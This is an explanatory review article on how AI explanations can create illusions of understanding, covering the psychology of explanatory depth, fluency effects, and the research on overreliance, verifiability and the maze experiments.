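# Illusions of understanding produced by AI explanations

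## What understanding is, and how people misjudge their own

An illusion of understanding is the mistaken belief that one has understood something. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied such illusions in people who read textbooks, watch videos or use household devices. These illusions are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because chatbots and other AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons tend to read well. Some researchers, including the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett, worry that AI tools leave people believing they understand more than they do. Others hold that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. Still others think that people can often rely on an AI system without understanding the matter themselves, much as they rely on a doctor. The disagreement matters in practice because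 some laws and rules require a person to understand an AI result, or to receive an explanation of it, before anyone acts on it.

In a puzzle from a physics course, scraps of paper lie on the bottom of a glass of water. Someone stirs the water and takes the spoon out, and after a while the scraps rise and collect in the middle of the bottom. Asked to explain this in early 2023, ChatGPT named a "buoyancy effect". It said that stirring creates a current that pushes the scraps up, that they sink again because they are heavier than water, and that they come to rest in the middle through "the natural balancing of the currents". This is easy to follow, but the last step doesn't explain why balanced currents would leave the scraps in the middle rather than at the edge. The scraps collect there because friction slows the water that touches the bottom of the glass, and the difference in speed sets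 up a second circulation. Water rises at the centre, moves outward near the top, goes down along the wall and flows back inward along the bottom, carrying the scraps with it.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, showed 102 physics students this answer, two other faulty ChatGPT answers and a correct one written by the researchers, all labelled as ChatGPT's. The students rated the language of the buoyancy answer about as highly as that of the correct one. They rated its accuracy only slightly lower, and no other faulty answer came as close. On two easier questions, students who expected to do well in an exam on the topic distinguished good answers from bad ones more sharply. On the stirred-water question, which was new to most of them, their expected marks made almost no difference. Current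 AI systems make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so readers encounter them less often, but this probably has much less effect on how well readers spot them.

Felt understanding is how well a person reports understanding something. Tested understanding is how well the person can explain it unaided, predict new cases, answer what-if questions or find errors. A student may feel that the buoyancy answer makes sense, but it doesn't help the student predict what would happen if the bottom of the glass had no friction. Someone who has grasped the real mechanism can say that the inward flow would vanish and the scraps would no longer gather in the middle.

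*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (Kulgemeyer and Wittwer, 2022) reports an experiment, without AI, in which learners' belief that they had understood did not match what they had learned. The researchers made two videos about force, matched for length and clarity. One taught the accepted physics, and the other taught two common misconceptions, that a body needs a constant push to keep moving and that a body can store force. They randomly assigned 149 learners, most of whom knew little physics, to one video or the other. Both groups believed equally firmly that they had understood, but those who saw the faulty video came away with more misconceptions and fewer correct ideas. Learners therefore could not tell from their feeling of having understood which video they had seen. The researchers had predicted that the faulty video would produce the stronger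 belief, because it fits everyday experience, but it did not.

In a narrow sense, these learners had understood their video well, but the video was wrong. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) counts such cases as illusions too, because the learner believes the explanation is correct, strongly believes they understood it, and is mistaken about at least one of these. So a person can fall into the illusion by misunderstanding a correct explanation or by understanding an incorrect one.

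### Understanding as a model and as an ability

Philosophy and psychology offer two main kinds of answer to what the learners would have needed in order to understand force, according to *Machine understanding* by Chen, Grimm and colleagues. The paper is about what AI systems understand, but both kinds of account began as accounts of people. On model-based accounts, understanding something means having the right thing inside, typically a mental representation of how its parts depend on one another. On ability-based accounts, understanding something means being able to perform well with it.

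Their example is two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations. The other computes it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On one test, the table gets 83% of the answers right and the formula 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will conclude that the table has more of it, while one who cares about what is inside the program will prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time and gravity.

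The philosopher James Woodward offers a way to test understanding more deeply than the score does. On his view, a person who understands how something works can answer the question "What if things had been different?" If the object were falling on the Moon, someone with the formula could predict its fall by changing the value of *g*, while someone with only the table would need new measurements made there.

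Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, builds on Woodward and treats understanding as a set of abilities. People show that they understand a thing by controlling or repairing it, predicting what it will do, and answering questions about why it behaves as it does. The wider the range of cases they can handle, the deeper their understanding. Ylikoski grants that a mental model may cause these abilities, but argues that people judge both someone's understanding and their mental model by performance.

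Researchers who run experiments on readers of AI explanations mostly have to adopt Ylikoski's view, because they cannot inspect a reader's mental model directly. The model-based view is still useful as a warning about test design. A person who has just read a chatbot's solution can often repeat it, much as the table returns an entry. Posing the same problem again will not show whether the person has a mental model behind the answer, but posing a changed problem might.

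Philosophers also dispute whether understanding has to rest on true beliefs. Physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes, which do not exist, and some philosophers conclude that a falsehood can provide understanding. Their opponents reply that the understanding never comes from the idealised part. The buoyancy story supports neither side because, unlike a frictionless plane, it does not lead to correct answers about other cases.

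If understanding is an ability, the feeling of understanding is separate from it and can be mistaken. J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that general overconfidence shapes this feeling so often that it is a highly unreliable guide. Ylikoski gives a similar warning for different reasons. He objects that Trout cited no studies of how people judge explanations, and that critics have since attacked the research on general overconfidence on which Trout relied. He also disagrees with Trout's decision to give up the notion of understanding altogether. In his account, the feeling helps people recognize when they know enough and can stop looking, which saves them from endless inquiry into everyday things such as zippers and toilets. A false feeling of understanding is therefore harmful, because it leads people to stop checking too soon.

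### The illusion of explanatory depth

Ylikoski's evidence comes from experiments that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 as *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They found an effect they named the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Ylikoski describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

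1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7. Sample explanations of a crossbow show them what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these items. After each one they rate again how well they had understood the item at the start.
4. They answer a question that nobody could get right without knowing the mechanism, and rate once more.
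5. They read a short expert explanation and give a last rating in its light.

Ylikoski reports that in several studies, participants' ratings of their own understanding dropped strongly each time they rated themselves again, and that many were shocked at how little they knew. But ratings fell little or not at all when Rozenblit and Keil asked about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. They took this contrast as evidence against general overconfidence as the explanation, because overconfidence should inflate ratings for every kind of knowledge.

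Keil suggested four causes. People mistake what they can see in an object for what they remember about it. They understand what a part does (brakes stop the car) and assume they also understand the mechanisms that make it work. They have no clear idea what a complete explanation would look like, so they cannot easily test themselves. And they seldom have to explain anything, so they have few failures to learn from. At least the first and last causes plausibly apply to someone reading a chatbot's solution, because the whole argument is on the screen and the reader has produced none of it.

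The usual interpretation of the falling ratings is that trying to explain a zipper shows people the gaps in what they know about zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this with one change to the experiment. Their 240 participants rated their understanding of six devices and tried to explain one, but then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one they had tried to explain, and how similar the devices were made no detectable difference.

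A second experiment added a group who copied out a dull paragraph describing a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, by about half as much as in the group that explained something. In a third experiment, the items came from three fields, and explaining a zipper, for example, could lower people's ratings of how well they understood snow or trade with China. Participants who explained a speedometer reported understanding speedometers slightly better afterwards, but the other items less well.

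This does not fit the usual interpretation well. If explaining something only revealed gaps in people's understanding of that thing, explaining a zipper should not make them doubt their understanding of snow. Meyers and colleagues propose two alternatives. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing to explain one topic may make them humbler about the rest. Or there may be no special illusion about mechanisms, only general overconfidence that a failed explanation reduces. The existing experiments cannot distinguish between these alternatives. The contrast with procedures would favour separate illusions, but Meyers and colleagues mention unpublished work by Roeder and Nelson in which explaining how to boil an egg also lowered people's ratings of other things.

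Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, objected that rating everything on one page invites people to compare the items. Wilson used six explained devices, six unexplained ones and a different analysis, and still found that the drop in ratings spread to the unexplained devices, whose ratings fell even further. The finding looks fairly solid, whatever its cause.

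The copying group matters just as much to readers of this literature, because part of the fall comes merely from asking people twice. Meyers and colleagues call that part very small (about a tenth of a standard deviation), and if the fall after a real explanation was only about double that, it was modest too. The wording of the question may also contribute. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people who hear "How does this work?" may think of operating a device rather than its inner workings, and trying to explain it could then change how they interpret the question. Meyers and colleagues tried to rule this out in their later experiments by telling participants from the start to think of the causal chain, but ratings still fell.

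The before-and-after comparison uses two reports of felt understanding. A lower second rating shows that people have lost some confidence, but not how far the first rating was from their actual understanding. To measure that gap, researchers have to assess the explanations people write or give them problems to solve. Likewise, a study that only asks participants how well they understood a chatbot's answer measures felt understanding, even if it asks them several times.

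### Kinds of AI explanation

People use the word "explanation" for several different things that AI systems produce. Some systems score how much each input affected the output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the scores might show that a short credit history made refusal more likely and a steady income made it less likely. Software often estimates these scores by changing or hiding one input at a time and recording how the output changes. The scores describe the model, at least approximately, but they don't show that the refusal was right.

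A justification is an explanation that argues that an answer is right, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. The buoyancy answer and a worked proof from a chatbot are both justifications. A reasoning trace is the text a language model generates before its final answer. Some products show users the whole trace, and others show only a summary, which can leave out or smooth over a step.

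An explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what led the system to its answer. This is separate from whether the reasoning is sound. A chatbot might recall an answer from its training data and then write a valid derivation that played no part in finding it. A faithful explanation can also contain bad reasoning. *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them* (Borse, Bralin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, followed its written reasoning on physics problems but did not evaluate the steps. A user could have correctly trusted that text as a record of how the model reached its answer and still been misled about the physics.

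Which of these qualities a person needs depends on what they are trying to understand. Chen and colleagues argue that any claim about understanding should name its target, advice that also applies to human readers. The applicant who wants to know why the bank refused needs a faithful account of the model, whereas the student with the glass of water needs correct physics, and how the chatbot arrived at it hardly matters.

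### Accepting and rejecting answers

Whatever people understand, they must in the end use an AI answer or decline to. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Needless rejection |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI answers. Discrimination is the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, and acceptance bias is a general readiness to accept AI answers, right or wrong. Psychologists have formulas for separating discrimination from acceptance bias, but simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones without explanations, and 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones with them. The gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points in both cases, so by this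 rough measure the explanations have made the reader more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Yet if the AI is right 90% of the time, the share of correct decisions rises from 61% to 77%. A study that reported only that increase would make the explanations look very helpful, even though overreliance rose by two thirds.

Much of the evidence from classrooms is incomplete. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students with a background in physics access to ChatGPT for four hard problems. The students mistook nearly half of the solutions they produced with its help for correct ones. This is heavy overreliance, though on a model that is now long out of date. The researchers also chose the problems because ChatGPT could not solve them directly, so the figure is a poor guide to how often students go wrong in ordinary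 use.

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a later experiment in which 177 people learned statistics with a chatbot that had factual errors deliberately planted in its answers. They had a textbook, a search engine and a small cash bonus for reporting problems, but still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Their practice results suggest that most failed to notice the errors, rather than noticing them and not reporting them. Learners who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners who encountered none.

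Polish seems to account for some of this. Borse and colleagues had 15 groups of students solve a related physics problem and then judge a solution by o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Many groups accepted it largely because it looked polished and organised. The solution skipped a numerical calculation that the answer needed and gave a rough description instead. This flaw does not fit neatly into the table, since the model made no false step. Nine other groups had first practised criticising an AI solution with guiding questions, and several caught the omission. With so few groups, the comparison is only exploratory.

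*Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026) found that none of 20 trainee physics teachers accepted an AI solution outright. They first listed what they would check in a classmate's solution, tried a problem about the electric field of a charged rod, and then read an AI solution to it once. Sixteen leaned towards accepting it but wanted to check something first, and four withheld acceptance. All 20 AI solutions were correct, so the study cannot show whether these readers would have caught a wrong one. Their reasons for caution also differed. Those who had solved at least part of the problem checked signs, units and the logic of the steps. The 12 who had not reached a consistent result could not follow the integrals, and several said so. They could not judge the solution, but they knew that they did not understand it, and that feeling served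 as a signal not to stop yet, which is the role Ylikoski describes.

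## The case that AI explanations create false understanding

The trainee teachers who could not follow the integrals at least knew that they could not. A smoother explanation might have removed that awareness without improving their grasp of electric fields. Researchers who think AI explanations create false understanding fear that this happens often, and that it can happen even when the AI is right. Someone can read a correct proof, feel that they have mastered it, and still be unable to say which step would fail if one assumption changed.

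The best-known version of the argument is about scientists. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) warned of a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". They don't oppose using AI in research, and they consider the risk low when scientists use it for routine emails or for code they could have written themselves.

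Messeri and Crockett reviewed recent papers that proposed uses for AI and found four roles that scientists imagine for it. As an Oracle, AI would search and summarise a literature too large for anyone to read, and suggest hypotheses. As a Surrogate, it would supply data that are hard to collect, for instance by answering survey questions in place of human participants. As a Quant, it would analyse datasets too large or complex for people to handle. As an Arbiter, it would review submitted papers or predict which published findings other researchers could replicate. In every role, scientists hope that AI will save time and remove human bias. Using AI in some roles would also create demand for it in others, since Surrogates would produce more data for Quants to analyse, leading to more papers for Arbiters to review and Oracles to summarise.

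These hopes give scientists reasons to trust the tools. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, required deliberation or was difficult, and when the workload was heavy. Research has all of these features. People also tend to trust those who seem to understand a subject deeply, and descriptions of AI as superhuman make it seem to have that understanding. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who treat an AI system as a knowledgeable colleague become vulnerable to illusions of explanatory depth, exploratory breadth and objectivity.

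### Depth, breadth and objectivity

Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of explanatory depth in people's understanding of zippers and crossbows. In Messeri and Crockett's example, a scientist uses an AI model to predict a phenomenon, sees that the model is 97% accurate, and believes they understand the phenomenon better than they do. But a model can predict very well while bearing little relation to the process that produced the data. The table of past falls is an example. Researchers call the scientist's mistake the prediction–explanation fallacy.

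The risk is greater when scientists work outside their own field, where they tend to trust AI more and are less able to notice that a result is too good to be true. The illusion also affects people who aren't scientists. Messeri and Crockett cite Fisher and Oppenheimer, who found in 2021 that students overestimated their own knowledge when they answered test questions with AI assistance.

Explanations could make illusions of understanding worse. According to Messeri and Crockett, people prefer explanations that are simple, broad and quantitative, and that reduce a thing to its parts. Scientists want AI tools to provide such answers, for example a short summary of a whole literature or a single score for a paper's quality. These answers can make scientists feel they understand a subject when they have seen only a simplified version of it.

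The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that researchers are exploring every testable hypothesis, when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Social science narrowed in a similar way when online studies became popular. Researchers came to measure what people report about themselves more often than what they do, because self-reports are easy to collect online. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI tool has no point of view, or can represent every point of view, when it reflects its training data and its developers. A social scientist who surveys a thousand simulated participants might think they have heard from a whole society.

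Breadth and objectivity concern what a whole field studies and who studies it, so they apply only loosely to a person reading a single answer. Explanatory depth matters as much to a student or a loan applicant as to a scientist.

Messeri and Crockett think these illusions make their own harm hard to notice, because people who feel that they understand something have little reason to look for what they are missing. The same thing can happen to a whole field, which Messeri and Crockett compare to a monoculture, a single crop that is efficient to grow but that one pest can destroy. If researchers all ask the questions that AI handles well, they publish more papers and the field seems to be thriving, but it loses the people and methods that might have exposed an error or led to different questions. Messeri and Crockett therefore doubt that better models will solve the problem. Researchers would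 still leave those other questions unasked even if a model made no errors, and they might trust a more humanlike model even less critically.

This is also the hardest part of the argument to test. If the illusion hides the harm it does, scientists' satisfaction with their AI tools is not evidence for or against it. Messeri and Crockett present the narrowing of science as a risk and do not measure it. The illusion of explanatory depth is easier to study, because researchers can compare what people think they understand with what they can do. This part of the argument rests on psychological experiments, most of which predate ChatGPT.

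### Knowledge within reach

People may gain a false sense of understanding by confusing what they can look up with what they know. In 2015, the psychologist Matthew Fisher and his colleagues Goddu and Keil reported nine experiments on this. They used questions that call for an explanation, such as why Swiss cheese has holes or how tornadoes form. Some participants searched the internet for explanations to a first set of questions, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could answer a second set of questions on unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher.

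Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, pointed out that Fisher and his colleagues never collected answers to the questions, so they could show that searching raised people's ratings but not that the ratings were too high. Mattes and Pieschl therefore had 166 people write one explanation with the internet and one without it, and subtracted independent raters' marks for each answer from the writer's own confidence in it. On a scale with a maximum of 7, people overestimated themselves by 0.60 points before writing with the internet and by 0.25 points before writing without it. After writing, the figures were 0.55 and 0.25.

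These differences are small and only just statistically significant. They also concern people's confidence in an answer they wrote with internet access, which is not quite the same as confidence in their own knowledge. People's judgments became more accurate when Mattes and Pieschl showed them the marking scheme in advance. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from having only a vague idea of what a full explanation requires, which is one of the causes Keil suggested for the illusion of explanatory depth.

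The effect on unrelated questions is less well established. In an experiment with 184 participants, using the internet led people to overestimate their performance on the questions they used it to answer, but not on later, unrelated ones. It also improved their answers, though by less than they thought.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, some participants saw only a list of search results, with short previews of the pages, before they read the explanations. They became as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh propose that the preview makes the text seem familiar when people read it.

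If so, people may be mistaking familiarity for knowledge, rather than mistaking the internet's knowledge for their own. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) supports the older interpretation with eight experiments on 1,917 people. If access to information inflates confidence, having a chatbot available might be enough to inflate it, even before the chatbot has explained anything. But if familiarity is the cause, the riskier design may be an answer that opens with a summary and then goes through the same points in detail.

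### Ease and irrelevant detail

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take something in or bring it to mind. A statement that is easy to read seems more likely to be true, and a subject that is easy to read about seems easier to master. Fluency is often a useful cue, because people do find it easier to read about things they already understand. But it misleads them when the text is easy to read for another reason, such as the writer's skill. Chatbots write fluently about almost anything, partly because their training rewards convincing text.

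Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that when answers are easy to find, as many now are because search engines display them directly, people become more confident in the knowledge in their own heads. Ease of reading may well have the same effect. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's two physics videos were equally clear and left learners equally sure that they had understood, as one would expect if clarity determined how sure they felt. But the researchers did not vary clarity, so their experiment can't show that it did. Testing this would require comparing a clear and a clumsy version of the same explanation.

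Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more satisfying. Weisberg and colleagues showed this in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones merely restated it. Each kind came with or without a statement about the brain that had no bearing on its logic. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that people without advanced training preferred the explanations that mentioned the brain.

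Across 60 experiments, the effect of irrelevant neuroscience is mild but reliable, though it varies a good deal between experiments. It is stronger when people can compare the same explanation with and without the neuroscience, which readers of a chatbot's answer normally cannot do. It is also stronger when researchers ask how satisfied people are or how well they understand than when they ask how convincing an explanation is or what verdict a juror should reach. Irrelevant detail may therefore raise people's sense of understanding more than it changes what they accept.

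Other features make explanations more satisfying, whether or not they improve them. In an experiment with 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that longer explanations were more satisfying. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reviews research which found that people also prefer explanations with more causes, and ones that add an empty label. The "buoyancy effect" in ChatGPT's answer about the stirred water was such a label, because it named the movement of the scraps without explaining it. A long reasoning trace may also be satisfying, even if most of its steps had little to do with the answer.

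### Does other people's understanding rub off?

The psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb proposed that people's sense of understanding depends partly on what others in their community understand. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), they told participants about invented discoveries, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. They said either that scientists understood the phenomenon or that scientists did not yet understand it, and asked participants to rate their own understanding from 1 to 7.

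Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports that in a first experiment, 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at 2.42 on average when scientists understood it and 1.79 when scientists did not. A second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but could not share the explanation because it was a government secret. The average rating was 1.93 when the explanation was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when there was none. Sloman and Rabb concluded that other people's knowledge affects one's own sense of understanding only when it seems accessible. Two larger experiments made some other interpretations less likely, such as that participants were rating how understandable the phenomenon was, or that they mistook the brief description for an explanation.

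This result seems to fit the case against AI explanations very well, because a chatbot is about as accessible as an expert can be. Messeri and Crockett cite it, and Messeri used the idea to explain the illusion of explanatory depth in a Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, saying that when someone in your community claims to know something, you tend to assume that you know it too.

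But Sloman and Rabb's basic comparison doesn't show whether expert knowledge raises ratings or expert ignorance lowers them. Testing this requires a neutral condition that leaves out what the experts know. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, included one in an experiment with Chinese students. They predicted that expert knowledge would raise ratings, so neutral ratings would be as low as those under expert ignorance. Instead, ratings averaged 2.88 when experts understood, 2.78 in the neutral condition and 2.60 when experts did not understand. The neutral ratings were significantly higher than those under expert ignorance, but not significantly lower than those under expert understanding. Fullerton and colleagues added that their data could not rule out that expert knowledge also raises ratings, and that participants had answered faster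 than they had hoped.

*The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* gives a firmer answer, from three experiments with 1,080 participants in total. People rated their own understanding lower when told that experts did not understand something than when told nothing about experts. Being told that experts did understand it made no difference. The pattern held for both invented scientific phenomena and public policy proposals.

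This weakens the claim that people feel they understand something because an expert, or an AI system, understands it. It also makes the secrecy result harder to interpret, since secrecy may have lowered people's ratings rather than access raising them. A defender of the original effect could reply that people normally assume somebody understands how things work, and that this assumption already raises even the neutral ratings. That is possible, but then an AI system that evidently knows the answer should raise them little further.

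The rest of the case does not depend on this effect. Participants in these experiments received no explanation, but chatbot users usually get one. Familiarity, ease of reading and irrelevant detail could still give them a false sense of understanding.

### What the view predicts

If people judge their own understanding by such cues, and AI explanations provide them whether or not the reader learns anything, then people who read an AI explanation should report understanding more than people who see only the answer, but should do no better on tests of understanding. A weaker version of the view allows test scores to rise a little, as long as reported understanding rises more.

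The view also predicts that explanations make people accept more answers, both right and wrong, without changing how well they tell the two apart. This also assumes that people who feel they understand an answer are more likely to accept it. The neuroscience experiments suggest that this link may be weak, so this prediction could be wrong even if the first is right.

*Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* offers a partial parallel from web search. People answered questions, searched the web and answered again. Their confidence rose for both right and wrong answers, as the view would predict. They were confident in 61.6% of their right answers before searching and 95.5% after, and in 55.3% of their wrong answers before and 82.0% after. But searching also improved accuracy. Of 905 answers that people gave both before and after searching, 636 were right the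 first time and 750 the second. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also widened, from about 6 percentage points to about 13, so confidence became a slightly better guide to who was right, though still a poor one.

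## The case that explanations help when they make checking easier

The people who searched the web in that last experiment became more confident in wrong answers, but they also corrected some, presumably because they found something to check their answers against. Some researchers believe AI explanations can work the same way. They think people accept wrong answers when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, so whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on whether it makes checking easy enough.

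### Which explanations let a reader verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the AI's answer is correct. They wanted to explain why a person working with an AI that gave explanations had outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone in a few experiments, but not in most.

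Suppose someone has to say whether a maze has a way through, and an AI system answers yes. Without an explanation, the person can only trust the answer or solve the maze. If the system also marks a route, the person just has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions seem to be hard to find but are quick to check. (The comparison is loose, since a computer solves mazes easily.)

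Their contrasting case is a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI system wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the words that most influenced the label. The highlighted praise looks like a good reason for the label, but the reader has to read the whole review to find out whether the praise outweighs the rest. Fok and Weld cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which such highlights helped no more than showing the AI's confidence.

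Highlighting can help people check an answer. When someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the system highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace as Ulm, reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer.

An explanation of how an AI reached its answer can sometimes expose an absurd mistake, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because AI systems often go wrong for reasons that look credible. An answer can also be right for a bad reason, so a person who spots the bad reason still has to solve the problem from scratch. They conclude that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful, as long as the reader can use it to check the answer.

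Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together beat either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so without the explanations. This fits the theory perfectly, but the fit may be misleading because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, presumably knowing how the experiments had come out.

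Verification is also a matter of degree. If a route crosses a wall, the reader can see that it is bad, but the maze may still have a way through. A route to one exit is little help in deciding which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the reader would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

### Weighing effort against gain

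Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, adapt a model from behavioural economics to explain when checking is easy enough for people to do it. In this model, a person who receives an AI answer can accept it, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. People weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain from it, often without being aware of it. On this account, many experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI system explains its calorie estimate for a photographed meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes much the same guesswork as estimating the calories alone.

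An invented example shows how the weighing works. A correct answer earns 25 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and checking finds and fixes 70% of its errors. Checking pays only when the AI is wrong and the check succeeds, so the average gain in dollars is

0.25 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.035,

or 3.5 cents. (This assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one.) Someone who would need at least 4 cents to make the effort will accept the answer unchecked.

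An explanation could change this decision by reducing the effort of checking, say from 4 cents' worth to 2. It could also raise the chance of success. If the reader found and fixed 95% of errors, checking would gain 4.75 cents and be worth the original 4 cents of effort. A marked route through a maze probably makes checking both easier and more likely to succeed. A polished justification might instead hide the error, and if it cut the chance of success to 30%, checking would gain only 1.5 cents.

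Someone who can spot an AI's error may still be unable to fix it. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right, and who solve the problem themselves when it is wrong. If the AI is right only 10% of the time, a person who could solve 80% of the problems alone gets 82% right with its help, and one who could solve half of them alone gets 55%.

As AI systems become more accurate, people gain less by checking them. At 95% accuracy, the gain in the example falls to under 0.9 cents, and the reward would have to rise to a dollar to bring it back to 3.5 cents. People who respond to such incentives will check good systems less, so they will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. Checking less can still be sensible. Fok and Weld argue that someone who is right 60% of the time should, if unsure, accept the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though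 it will very occasionally be wrong.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who review code written by AI, and proposes that verifying the code must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, because accepting code unread takes almost no effort. In the model, the expected benefit of checking only has to outweigh the effort, and that benefit may be large for code that handles payments.

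### The maze studies

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 online workers in total. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer, and others also saw an explanation. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route in its explanation crossed a wall.

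The first study varied the size of the maze. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (2022), an earlier workshop paper on this study, gives statistical estimates that imply roughly these rates of overreliance for a typical participant and maze:

| Size of maze | AI answer only | AI answer with marked route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25 × 25 | 20% | 9% |
| 50 × 50 | 67% | 27% |

The difference is clear for the largest mazes. For the middle size it could be due to chance, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction there too. On the smallest mazes, people hardly needed the AI. Participants who saw marked routes also got more of the largest mazes right overall, so they were not simply rejecting more answers.

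In the second study, some participants read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. On the two larger maze sizes, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high as with a marked route. (Odds are the ratio of acceptances to rejections, so this does not mean that they accepted five times as many wrong answers.) Written directions worked no better than no explanation.

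The third study made the mistakes in the largest mazes more obvious. For 16 people the marked route stopped when it hit a wall, and for 15 others it turned blue beyond the wall. Nobody who saw the blue routes accepted a wrong answer. But 15 people is a very small sample, and software that can change the colour at a wall has already detected the mistake, so it could withhold the answer instead.

In the fourth study, each of 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate. They were about 12 times as high without a marked route as with one, so marking the route made more difference than multiplying the pay by 50. The effect of pay still supports the idea that people choose how hard to check, because higher pay doesn't make a wall any easier to see.

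In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer for one with an explanation. The workshop paper's estimates imply that on middle-sized mazes they would give up about 25 credits (2.5 cents) for a marked route, but only about 7 for written directions. On the smallest mazes, they would give up about 10 credits for a marked route.

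These studies mainly measured what people accepted, not whether they checked it. Someone who accepted a wrong answer on a large maze may have followed the route and missed the wall. Before using mazes, the researchers had begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but they saw no large effect and stopped early. They suspect that the harder version, which had five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy to skim, and many participants did report skimming or searching.

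That is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the model. Whenever an explanation fails to help, a defender can reply that it did not reduce the effort of checking enough. A fair test would measure that effort separately, for instance by timing people as they check, and then predict overreliance from it. The study with credits partly does this. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also provides some evidence from outside mazes, reporting that explanations reduced overreliance on wrong spelling and grammar corrections.

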